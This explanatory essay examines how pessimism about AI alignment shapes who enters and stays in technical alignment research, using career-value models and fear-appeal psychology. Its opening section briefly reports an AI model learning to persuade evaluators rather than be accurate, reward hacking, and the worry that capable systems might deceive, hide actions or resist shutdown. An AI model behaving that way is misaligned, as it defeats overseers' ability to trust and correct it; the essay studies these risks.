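# How Pessimism About AI Alignment Affects Who Joins and Who Stays in Technical Research

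## What does alignment pessimism mean, and what could it do to a research field?

Alignment pessimism is the belief that researchers are unlikely to solve the AI alignment problem before developers build AI systems that are dangerous without a solution. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Many people who work on the problem are pessimistic in this sense. Their pessimism may affect who takes up the work and who stays in it. It could plausibly attract people who want to work on an urgent, unsolved problem, but it may also drive people off by making the problem look hopeless.

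### The problem and the people who work on it

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs score well on some measure. They do not write out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict how the finished model will behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes two ways training can go wrong. First, the measure may be a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making them more accurate. Second, the model may learn something other than what the developer intended. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old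 spot.

Neither failure hurt anyone. The worry is that more capable systems with more freedom to act might give false information, hide what they are doing or resist shutdown in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues call alignment "an open scientific problem" and say it is unclear whether existing lines of research will be enough as systems improve.

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on this problem. It differs from AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions and agreements that control how AI is developed and used, and from pause advocacy, which campaigns to halt or slow the development of the most capable systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical field to the philosophical writing of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their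 concerns into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a loophole, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Several research agendas have developed since, each with its own account of the problem and its own methods. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of models, while AI control researchers look for ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

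Many of these researchers work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at non-profits such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Alignment Research Center, at universities, or for public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some newcomers arrive through doctoral study in machine learning. Many come through the field's own courses, fellowships and grants, which people in the field call field-building. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a parallel system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their own work without going through the usual academic channels. This makes entry quick, and it also means that most of a newcomer's teachers and funders already take the danger seriously.

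### What p(doom) leaves out

People in the field often sum up their outlook as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began in online discussion around 2009 and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the figure at 5%, and some well-known alignment researchers put theirs far higher.

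These probability estimates are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in 2023 that humanity had about a 50% chance of irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK institute, gave an estimate of 50% in October 2026, conditional on someone building superintelligence.

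A high p(doom) is also a different thing from alignment pessimism. Leave aside deliberate misuse, and a rough version of the estimate is a product:

p(doom) = P(alignment is unsolved when dangerous systems arrive) × P(catastrophe, given that it is unsolved)

Two researchers can have the same p(doom) even if only one is an alignment pessimist. For example, the pessimist might think alignment is 90% likely to remain unsolved, but put the chance of catastrophe in that case at 20% because they trust other safeguards to contain the failures. The other might think alignment is only 20% likely to remain unsolved, but that catastrophe is 90% likely if it does. Both have a p(doom) of 18%, but they have quite different reasons to take or refuse a job in technical research. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly divides the risk into separate premises and gives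 a probability for each.

### Four beliefs that come apart

Even the narrower idea of alignment pessimism bundles several beliefs together:

- The problem is technically hard, so that known methods will fail on systems more capable than people.
- The current effort is inadequate, because too few people work on the problem or because they work on the wrong parts of it.
- Time is short. A person's timelines are their estimate of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work.
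- Companies or governments will not act well. They will race, cut corners, or fail to use solutions that exist.

A person can hold any one of these without the others. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, was scathing about the effort going into alignment but optimistic about the problem itself. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning in general. OpenAI had about 400 staff, with around seven on the team working on aligning systems smarter than humans.

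The quality of the work troubled Aschenbrenner more than the number of researchers. The standard method then was to train models on human ratings of their answers, which worked well on the chatbots of 2023 but depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad. If a superhuman model proposes a complicated business plan with thousands of lines of code, its owner cannot tell whether the plan breaks the law, so cannot give the rating that would correct it. Aschenbrenner thought that interpretability might help if AGI was far away but would probably come too late if it was near, and that abstract theory was too remote from real systems. The most plausible plan was to use weaker, roughly aligned models to help supervise stronger ones. Aschenbrenner thought this might work, but called it a backup plan that the field was treating as its main one.

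Aschenbrenner still insisted in the essay that alignment is solvable. His main reason was that the lack of progress proved very little, because the effort spent on alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. He also argued that researchers could now run experiments on real models, whereas a few years earlier they had relied mostly on thought experiments, and that society might wake up to the danger as abruptly as it had to covid in early 2020. He wanted the best machine-learning researchers to join a programme on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American drive for covid vaccines. He later joined OpenAI's alignment team.

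The argument from neglect does not show that alignment is tractable. If hardly anyone has tried to solve the problem, failure so far is only poor evidence that it is impossible. Some readers made a related objection, that people, companies and nations are not aligned with one another, so there was little reason to expect an AI system to be aligned with all of them. Part of that dispute is over what "aligned" means. In what Christiano calls intent alignment, a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, which is a much weaker requirement than serving everyone's values at once. One reader proposed reversing the essay's outlook, with less faith in solving alignment and more in the public's ability to stop AI development. Someone persuaded of that would have good reason to campaign for a pause instead of joining an alignment team.

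A person can also doubt institutions without doubting the science. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the chance of an AI takeover under several levels of political and corporate commitment, from 7% if the world makes a serious, coordinated effort to 75% if almost nobody does. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they imply that most of the danger depends on how hard people try. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, expects governments to regulate too late and thinks no company is prepared to build AI safely, but he also reports never having been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control.

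By early 2026 some researchers had become much less worried about the technical side. Transformer reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was more guarded, saying the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman. So "pessimism about alignment" can describe people who agree on little except that things may go badly, and a finding about one of the four beliefs does not necessarily apply to the others.

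### What a pessimist might do

Someone who comes to believe that alignment is unlikely to be solved in time might join the field for that reason. Bengio is a partial example. After ChatGPT came out, he concluded that AI was much further along than he had expected and that nobody knew how to control it, so he changed research direction to work on the risks. The same belief might lead a capable student to choose another subject. This second reaction is much harder to observe, because people who never apply seldom write about their decision.

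Pessimism may lead some people already in the field to work harder and others to lose heart, though those who lose heart don't necessarily quit. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" there, in a remark to *Time* that Bengio quotes. He said people had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. This is one departing employee's impression of the company's staff at large, but figures on hiring and resignation would miss people who stay without much hope. Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity" recommended a more deliberate version of carrying on while expecting to fail.

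A researcher may also stay in the job but change what they work on. Someone who expects AGI in two years has reason to drop a ten-year research agenda for one that could help sooner, and may even stop writing papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that a person with such timelines might feel there was no time to be "standing around writing". Others may decide that the main obstacle is political and move to governance or to advocating a pause in AI development. Some may give up on AI risk and work on something else.

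### Leaving a company, leaving research, leaving the field

Persistence means continuing in technical alignment research, whoever the employer is, and it is what matters for the supply of technical researchers. Someone who leaves an employer may continue the same research elsewhere, and someone who leaves technical research may still work full-time on AI risk as a policy adviser or campaigner. Only people who stop working on AI risk have left the field. Reporters tend not to distinguish between these kinds of resignation.

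When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, said that Coxon had decided to "leave the industry". Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) placed the departure alongside earlier resignations from AI companies over similar fears. The resignation was not a loss to technical alignment research, because Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon's statement, reproduced in Andy Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), describes three years of that research. Hubinger, who does work on alignment, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling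 with our lives* (2026). Hubinger stayed at Anthropic despite having much the same fear as Coxon.

*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. Benton was optimistic about building the technical means to hold AI progress to a chosen pace, but pessimistic about finding the political will while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. People counting departures from technical alignment research could disagree about whether to include Benton. Testing AI systems is technical work, but Aschenbrenner's essay had classed the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, as closer to governance.

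Bengio's letter falls on the same side of the distinction. It urges people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies and invites them to places like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. If readers took this advice, it would shrink the companies' safety teams but not necessarily the field.

### Does urgency recruit, or does hopelessness deter?

Most of the argument about pessimism and careers involves two rival hypotheses. One is that a worse outlook attracts people to the field because it gives them a stronger reason to help. The other is that it deters them because any one person's work seems to matter less. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* puts the second idea bluntly, saying that if alignment is not solvable, "the alignment community is not viable".

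If urgency draws people into alignment research, those with short timelines and a low opinion of the current effort should be more likely to apply for training and jobs, and applications should rise after alarming news. People who become more optimistic should tend to leave, as at least one researcher has. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso thought that current methods would be enough.

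If hopelessness deters people from alignment research, the effect should appear among those who already accept that AI is dangerous. Among them, people who think alignment is close to impossible should apply less often than people who think it is hard but solvable. Researchers who lose confidence in the technical work should leave more often than their colleagues, and they should give futility as a reason. Gloomy statements by senior figures should reduce applications, especially from people with good alternatives.

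The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on different beliefs. Urgency comes mostly from believing that time is short and too little is being done, and hopelessness from believing that the problem is hard or from distrusting the institutions that would have to use a solution. In his essay, Aschenbrenner tries to create urgency without hopelessness. Both hypotheses could be true of the same person at different levels of worry, in which case interest in the work would rise with the sense of danger up to a point, then fall as the problem begins to look hopeless. A study that measures only p(doom) would not separate the two effects and might find no relationship between p(doom) and interest in the work.

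The pessimism of alignment researchers is also weak evidence of how pessimism affects who joins the field. They may have joined because they thought the problem was urgent. But reading the field's literature may both make people more pessimistic and put them in touch with employers, in which case neither the pessimism nor the job caused the other. Surveys of working researchers are also subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from those who stayed in it. They miss the people whom pessimism turned away, so a field could be full of pessimists even if pessimism had stopped many others from applying.

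## Does low confidence of success make joining less worthwhile?

Someone who wants only to do as much good as possible should join alignment research if one more researcher would help more there than elsewhere. Poor odds of success weaken the case for joining when the cause is the difficulty of the problem, but can strengthen it when the cause is a shortage of researchers.

The size of the danger does not settle the question. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly has no power over the coin. In the same way, a high p(doom) is no reason to become an alignment researcher unless the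 research could lower it. (Thornley thinks that one person's chance of averting catastrophe is small but far from absurd.) The value of joining is therefore a product:

value of joining = (value of success − value of failure) × change in the chance of success

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calculates the value of work against AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. Many people in the field consider the stakes so vast that almost any change in the odds is worth devoting a career to. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he finds that even a high risk of extinction is not enough to make reducing that risk by far the best use of resources. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, humanity gains less time by surviving this one.

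### The slope of the success curve

Suppose that solving alignment takes a certain amount of research progress, and nobody knows how much. Let x be the progress researchers make before dangerous systems arrive, and x₀ the progress that would give them even odds. In the standard model, the chance of success p follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

The constant k sets how steep the curve is. Differentiating gives the gain from a little more progress:

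dp/dx = k · p(1 − p)

In the middle of the curve, the unknown threshold may well be just ahead, so a small advance has a fair chance of crossing it. Near the bottom, the threshold is probably still far off, and near the top, researchers have probably already passed it.

| Chance of success, p | p(1 − p) | Relative to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 0.19 |
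| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 0.04 |

In the table, a person who thinks the chance of success is 10% has about a third as much reason to join as someone who thinks it is 50%, and at 1% there is almost no reason left. The table is symmetric, so 95% confidence of success gives as little reason to join as 5%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit because current methods seemed good enough, was at the optimistic end. *You don’t have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* responds to such optimists that the stakes make even a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction worth some effort to reduce. A pessimist could likewise argue that the stakes make a one-in-a-thousand chance of success worth some effort.

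The starting odds matter a great deal, though some forum writers doubt it. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* holds that any figure between 1% and 99% leads to much the same priorities. In the discussion below the post, its author argued that cutting the risk from 99% to 90% and cutting it from 10% to 1% both make the expected value of the future ten times greater. Only the first cut does, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The second raises it from 90% to 99%, an improvement of a tenth. Both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, and on the logistic curve they take the same amount of progress. Starting from even odds, that much progress would add 42 points.

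Measuring success in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), removes the effect of the starting point, because log odds rise in a straight line as progress accumulates. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) applied log odds to extinction because they stretch out probabilities near zero and one, where small differences can be important. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" later proposed judging work by how much it adds to humanity's log odds of survival, counting each doubling of the odds as one bit.

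Measuring progress in log odds lets people agree about a piece of research while disagreeing about the future. Suppose a breakthrough persuades one researcher to lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and another to lower theirs from 99% to 98%. These changes are similar in log odds, at 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits. But log odds can mislead as a guide to careers. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds a tenth of a percentage point, while raising it from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2 adds 17 points, though each is worth one bit. An impartial person should care about the points. A bit adds the most points when the chance is near 50%, and Yudkowsky's account of his own effort fits that pattern better than it fits a constant value per bit. He wrote that he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and eased off when it looked much worse.

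### Hard and empty against easy and crowded

So far the model assumes each person adds a fixed amount of progress. In most fields, a newcomer adds less when many others are already at work. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, considers a problem that is solved only once total effort reaches some threshold. If people cannot estimate the threshold even to within a factor of ten, it is reasonable to treat each doubling of effort as about equally likely to reach it. Going from 500 researchers to 1,000 then helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, so each newcomer to the smaller field contributes ten times as much. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, extends the argument from single problems to whole fields and finds support for it in data on drug approvals and past research.

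If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers N, one more researcher adds about 1/N to it. With k set to 1, which means that doubling the researchers doubles the odds, the gain from joining is:

p(1 − p) / N

Suppose one field has a 5% chance of success and 500 researchers, and another has a 50% chance and 5,000 researchers. One more person in the harder field adds 0.0475/500 = 0.000095 to the chance of success, or about 1 in 10,500. One more person in the easier field adds 0.25/5,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If success in each would be worth the same, the harder field is the better choice because it has a tenth as many researchers.

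The reason for the low odds therefore matters as much as the odds. On this model, if the field of 500 people has a 5% chance of success, it would need 9,500 people for an even chance. If it grew to that size, the gain from one further researcher would drop to little more than a quarter of what it was at 500. If the field instead stayed at 500 but the problem were harder, so that an even chance would take 49,500 people, the chance of success would fall to 1% and the gain from joining would fall to a fifth of what it was at 5%. Aschenbrenner's combination of beliefs, that the problem is solvable but hardly anyone is working on it, is thus about the best possible reason to join.

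### Doubt about how hard the problem is

Few people are sure of their odds, and this uncertainty changes the result. For someone certain that the chance of success is 5%, p(1 − p) is 0.0475. Someone else might think there is a 10% chance that alignment is moderately hard, with even odds of success, and a 90% chance that success is impossible. This person's overall odds are also 5%, but the corresponding figure is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, about half as much. The difference can be larger when the overall odds are near 50%. Someone who thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 99% or 1% has overall odds of 50% but almost no reason to join, because a newcomer could change little in either case.

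Doubt strengthens the case for joining when it makes a nearly hopeless view less pessimistic. Suppose a researcher's best guess is a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but they allow a 10% chance that they have misjudged the problem and the chance of success is really 50%. The expected gain from joining is then about 26 times what the best guess alone would give, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the best guess is wrong.

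*Senses of Alignment By Default* uses the term "affectable worlds" for the situations where effort matters most. Its author puts the chance that alignment is hard but tractable at a little under 50%, but still plans around that case. Special effort would be unnecessary if alignment were automatic and probably futile if it were intractable. *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* instead proposes that researchers as a group spread their work across levels of difficulty in proportion to how likely each is.

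Yudkowsky warned that people who plan around hopeful assumptions rarely make only one. They assume that alignment is tractable, then that companies will cooperate, then that there will be enough time. If each assumption has an independent one-in-ten chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand. The argument from uncertainty works only if the person accounts for how much every assumption lowers the odds.

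### Other uses of the same person

A fall in the value of alignment research is a reason to leave only if something else is now better. Suppose someone thinks the odds of solving alignment are 20%, and that at those odds they would do half as much good in policy work as in alignment research. If revising the odds to 5% cuts the value of their research by 70%, policy becomes the better choice, even though it is no more valuable than before. Someone can leave technical research this way without caring any less about the danger.

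Michael Dickens reasoned along these lines in a 2025 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He thought both technical research and policy were unlikely to prevent extinction, but was more hopeful about policy. He argued that researchers know enough about alignment to say they are nowhere near solving it, whereas it is less clear what it would take to pass good regulations. He also thought advocacy was much more neglected. Both points fit the model, since unclear odds leave room for a middling chance of success and neglect means a small N. However, the inputs are rough, as Dickens had no background in policy and had made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into each area.

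Pessimism about alignment strengthens the case for only some of the alternatives to alignment research. Forethought also considers work that would improve the future if humanity avoids an AI takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI. The value of that work is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If avoiding one depends on solving alignment, a person who lowers their estimate of the odds from 10% to 1% should value this work a tenth as much, but should also value alignment research about a ninth as much, so they have hardly any new reason to switch. They have more reason to switch to work that would help even if alignment stayed unsolved, above all slowing AI development. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* similarly argues that society should spend far more on research if the problem is about as big as the Apollo programme, but that enforcing a pause is the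 only rational course if the problem is impossible.

Career advisers make the hopeful version of the argument. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, introduces its review of technical safety research by saying that "these risks can be tackled". Its co-founder Benjamin Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) that nobody can guarantee a good outcome but that "there is a lot that can be done at the margin". Todd also said that people used to equate AI risk with alignment and assume that only technical researchers could help. Now, he said, many organisations report a shortage of managers and communicators. On this view, someone who despairs of the technical problem can still contribute in other roles.

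### What could change the answer

The penalty for pessimism depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose someone decides that even odds would take a hundred times the effort so far, when they had thought it would take ten times. On the logistic curve, the gain from joining falls by a factor of about eight. Cotton-Barratt also gives a formula for a problem that has already resisted some effort z and could need anything up to y. The chance that one more unit of effort solves it is:

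1 / (z · ln(y/z))

The same change of mind only halves this figure. So someone who has almost no idea how hard alignment is has much less reason to be discouraged than someone who trusts the logistic curve.

That result assumes that the problem is solvable and that researchers have some way to work on it. It also assumes that small efforts help, which isn't always true. Doubling the spending on a covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because developing and distributing one costs billions. If alignment also requires a large effort, joining a tiny field is worth little unless many others follow.

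It is also unclear whom to count in N. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the view that AI systems will do most of the important safety research in a final rush, which would make today's work marginal. Todd expects that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of about 10 million researchers. Human work done now will add very little if it is simply added to theirs, but if it gives them better ideas to start from, its value is multiplied by their number.

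More safety research could even make things worse. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that a developer may accept more risk than is good for society, but only up to some limit. Research that brings a system's risk just below that limit could then lead the developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

Short timelines lower the odds of success, and they also reduce the value of long training. In the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin (2026) considers a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and makes its holder 40% more effective until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, taking the degree and starting work immediately come out equal, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. The degree is the better choice if Levin weights each period by how many of the important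 decisions are likely to fall in it. Starting work immediately is better once he also assumes that a person has three times as much influence before 2029 as in the eight years after. The same calculation applies to a doctorate in machine learning, though Levin says his multipliers may be quite wrong.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) is more favourable to slow work, since a book with a one-in-five chance of arriving too late still keeps 80% of its expected value. One reader replied that short timelines deserve more attention because riskier worlds offer more leverage. On the logistic curve, leverage increases with risk only until the risk reaches 50%.

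All of these calculations treat researchers as interchangeable. Someone who would be ten times as productive in alignment as in policy should probably stay in alignment even if the chance of success falls from 50% to 5%, because that drop reduces the value of the work only about fivefold.

People also take jobs for reasons other than impact. A researcher may enjoy the problems, need the salary or like their colleagues, and none of these reasons depends much on the chance of success. Todd told Qureshi that he feels less stressed when he is doing his part. For people with such motives, the work can be worth doing even when the chance of success is so low that someone who cared only about impact would choose other work.

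## When does a frightening message lead to action, and when to withdrawal?

Experiments, mostly on health, show that a frightening message usually makes people somewhat more willing to act, especially if it also convinces them that the action would help. Most health warnings make a danger look worse and present the remedy as effective. The news that researchers are unlikely to solve alignment in time also makes the danger look worse, but it suggests that the obvious remedy, more alignment research, will probably fail.

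### Judging the danger, then the remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into protecting themselves. In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory to explain how people respond to fear appeals. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer-security warnings, divides the theory into two stages.

People first appraise the threat. They consider how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them, and they may feel afraid. They weigh this against the rewards of carrying on as before. If the threat outweighs those rewards, they appraise their ability to cope with it. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Together these judgments make up perceived efficacy. If it outweighs the drawbacks of acting, they become motivated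 to protect themselves and may change what they do.

A machine-learning student reads that advanced AI could kill everyone. Ignoring the warning might let them take an interesting job building ordinary products. If they take the threat seriously, they would then ask whether alignment research is likely to help and whether they are good enough to do it. They would also weigh the years of training and the other careers they would give up.

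Rogers's theory explains when a warning succeeds but not how it fails, as Allen and Witte point out in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (2004), a shortened French version of a review they published in English four years earlier. Kim Witte had proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to fill that gap. It builds on an older distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. The model has these steps:

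1. A person judges how serious the threat is and how exposed they are to it. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems real, they become afraid, and the fear makes them consider whether they can do anything about it.
3. If they believe that the recommended action would work and that they can do it, they try to control the danger, usually by taking the advice.
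4. If they doubt either of these things, they try to control their fear instead. They may deny the threat, avoid thinking about it, or dismiss the message as manipulation.

When a message contains nothing about efficacy, people fall back on their past experience and existing beliefs. Witte's model treats the two parts of threat as adding together, and likewise the two parts of efficacy, but threat and efficacy multiply:

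motivation to act = (severity + vulnerability) × (response efficacy + self-efficacy)

Nobody measures these quantities precisely enough to put numbers into the formula, but it implies that a message that doubled perceived threat and halved perceived efficacy would not change the motivation to act. It also implies that no amount of threat will produce action if perceived efficacy is zero.

The beliefs that make up alignment pessimism affect threat and efficacy differently. Short timelines make the threat more immediate, though they can also make research seem too slow to help. The belief that known methods will fail on more capable systems directly lowers response efficacy. The belief that too few people are working on the problem raises the threat but may also raise efficacy, since a newcomer could make more difference. Aschenbrenner's mix of urgency and optimism is close to the combination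 most likely to lead to action under Witte's model. A person's p(doom) measures threat but gives almost no information about efficacy.

### Hundreds of experiments, and several readings of them

In a typical experiment, one group sees a frightening message and another sees a milder one or none, and researchers compare the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such experiments. The usual measure is d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 62% of the comparison group.

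Allen and Witte combined results from more than a hundred articles. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, suspected that poor methods had confused the field, so they kept only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, used much broader criteria, accepting studies that measured attitudes or intentions as well as behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what each message told people about the remedy.

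| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of fear | Role of efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | More than 100 articles | r = 0.15 for behaviour (d about 0.30) | Efficacy helped, with no significant interaction with threat |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok | 6 experiments | d = 0.31 when efficacy was high | Threat had no significant effect when efficacy was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | d = 0.29 | d = 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
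| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | d = 0.31 | d = 0.35 when the message said the action works, 0.18 when it did not address this |

The two reviews share many experiments and an author, Albarracín, so their similar averages are weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Bigsby and Albarracín started from the list that Tannenbaum and colleagues had used, reused more than half of the earlier review's samples, and added only 15 comparisons.

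All four teams agree that efficacy helps, but they disagree about whether fear achieves anything without it. Witte's formula implies an interaction, in which the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Allen and Witte found no significant interaction. In their data, when the remedy was weak, a frightening message still persuaded people more than a mild one, which the model had not predicted. They warned that too few studies had varied both threat and efficacy for the test to be sensitive. Peters, Ruiter and Kok found a clear interaction, but in only six studies. Under high threat, adding efficacy had a large effect on behaviour (d = 0.71).

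The idea that fear also provokes defensiveness has better support. Allen and Witte found that stronger fear appeals increased defensive reactions (r = 0.20) slightly more than they increased the recommended behaviour. People who reacted defensively were also less likely to take the advice. The English original, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), reports that defensive reactions were greatest when a strong fear appeal came with little efficacy. A message can therefore increase the recommended behaviour on average while driving some of its audience to denial.

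### Does fear without efficacy backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues examined whether a fear appeal with no efficacy statement makes people behave worse than if they had never seen it, or only helps less than an appeal that includes one. They found that fear appeals without efficacy statements still had a positive effect, about half as large as that of appeals with them, and found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

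Some experiments in the database, however, went beyond leaving out reassurance and told people that the remedy was doubtful. In an HIV experiment, the threatening message raised people's intentions to protect themselves when it said that condoms prevent infection (d = 0.76), but lowered them slightly when it said that people can become infected even while using a condom (d = −0.19). Each comparison had only 30 people, so the small fall could easily be chance. In an anti-smoking experiment with more than 270 people in each comparison, the effect was strong under high efficacy (d = 0.81) and absent under low efficacy (d = −0.01).

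Bigsby and Albarracín tried to settle the matter by coding messages that discouraged people about the recommended action separately from messages that did not mention whether it worked or was difficult. In the 17 comparisons where the fear appeal cast doubt on whether the action worked, it still did somewhat better than the comparison message (d = 0.23). In the 10 where it called the action difficult, the effect was smaller (d = 0.09). Neither result differed significantly from that of messages that did not mention the point, and the researchers thought there were too few studies to draw conclusions. Experimenters seldom write discouraging messages, partly because they consider it unethical to persuade people that they cannot protect themselves.

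On this evidence, fear without efficacy usually works less well than fear with it, and sometimes does not work at all, but there is no reliable sign that it backfires. The evidence is thinnest for the kind of message that alignment pessimists send. A senior researcher who says publicly that alignment is close to hopeless openly discourages people about the remedy, as the HIV message did.

The reviewers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals were more effective when they told people the recommended action works, but that telling people they are capable of taking it (self-efficacy) had no detectable added effect. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six earlier meta-analyses, concluded nearly the opposite, that information about coping is most useful when it raises self-efficacy. Only one of the 84 manuscripts in Bigsby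 and Albarracín's review had varied self-efficacy on its own, so the dispute remains open.

Courses and fellowships can build newcomers' self-efficacy, the belief that they are able to do alignment research. They may do much less for someone who already feels able but doubts that anyone's alignment research will matter.

### Why effort might stop suddenly

Early theorists of fear appeals expected persuasion to rise with fear up to a moderate level and then fall, but experiments have mostly not supported this. In the 21 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues could fairly compare high and moderate fear, the difference was close to zero (d = −0.05), so the extra fear seemed neither to help nor to hurt. Bigsby and Albarracín mention newer experiments that test the same person at different levels of fear and do find a rise and fall, but there are too few for a meta-analysis.

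A different body of research predicts a sharp drop, but in response to difficulty, not fear. The psychologist Jack Brehm developed motivational intensity theory in the 1980s. It starts from the assumption that people don't waste effort, so they put in about as much as a task requires. A harder task therefore gets more effort, until success seems impossible or would cost more than it is worth. Then people stop trying. If D is the effort the task demands and M is the most effort that success would justify, the theory comes to:

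effort = D, if success is possible and D is no greater than M

effort = 0, otherwise

Suppose a project needs 50 hours of work a week, and a researcher thinks it is worth up to 60. If bad news raises the requirement to 58, the researcher works harder. If more bad news then raises it to 62, the researcher gives up. The second increase is half the size of the first, but it has a far larger effect on the researcher's effort, in the opposite direction.

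Psychologists usually test the theory by measuring how strongly the heart responds during a task. In *Task difficulty effects on cardiac activity*, Michael Richter, Alexandra Friedrich and Guido Gendolla (2008) gave people a memory task at one of four levels of difficulty. The response grew from the easy version to the hard one but was weak for the impossible one. The task took only minutes and participants had no long-term commitment to it, so the experiment is better evidence for this pattern than for any claim about careers.

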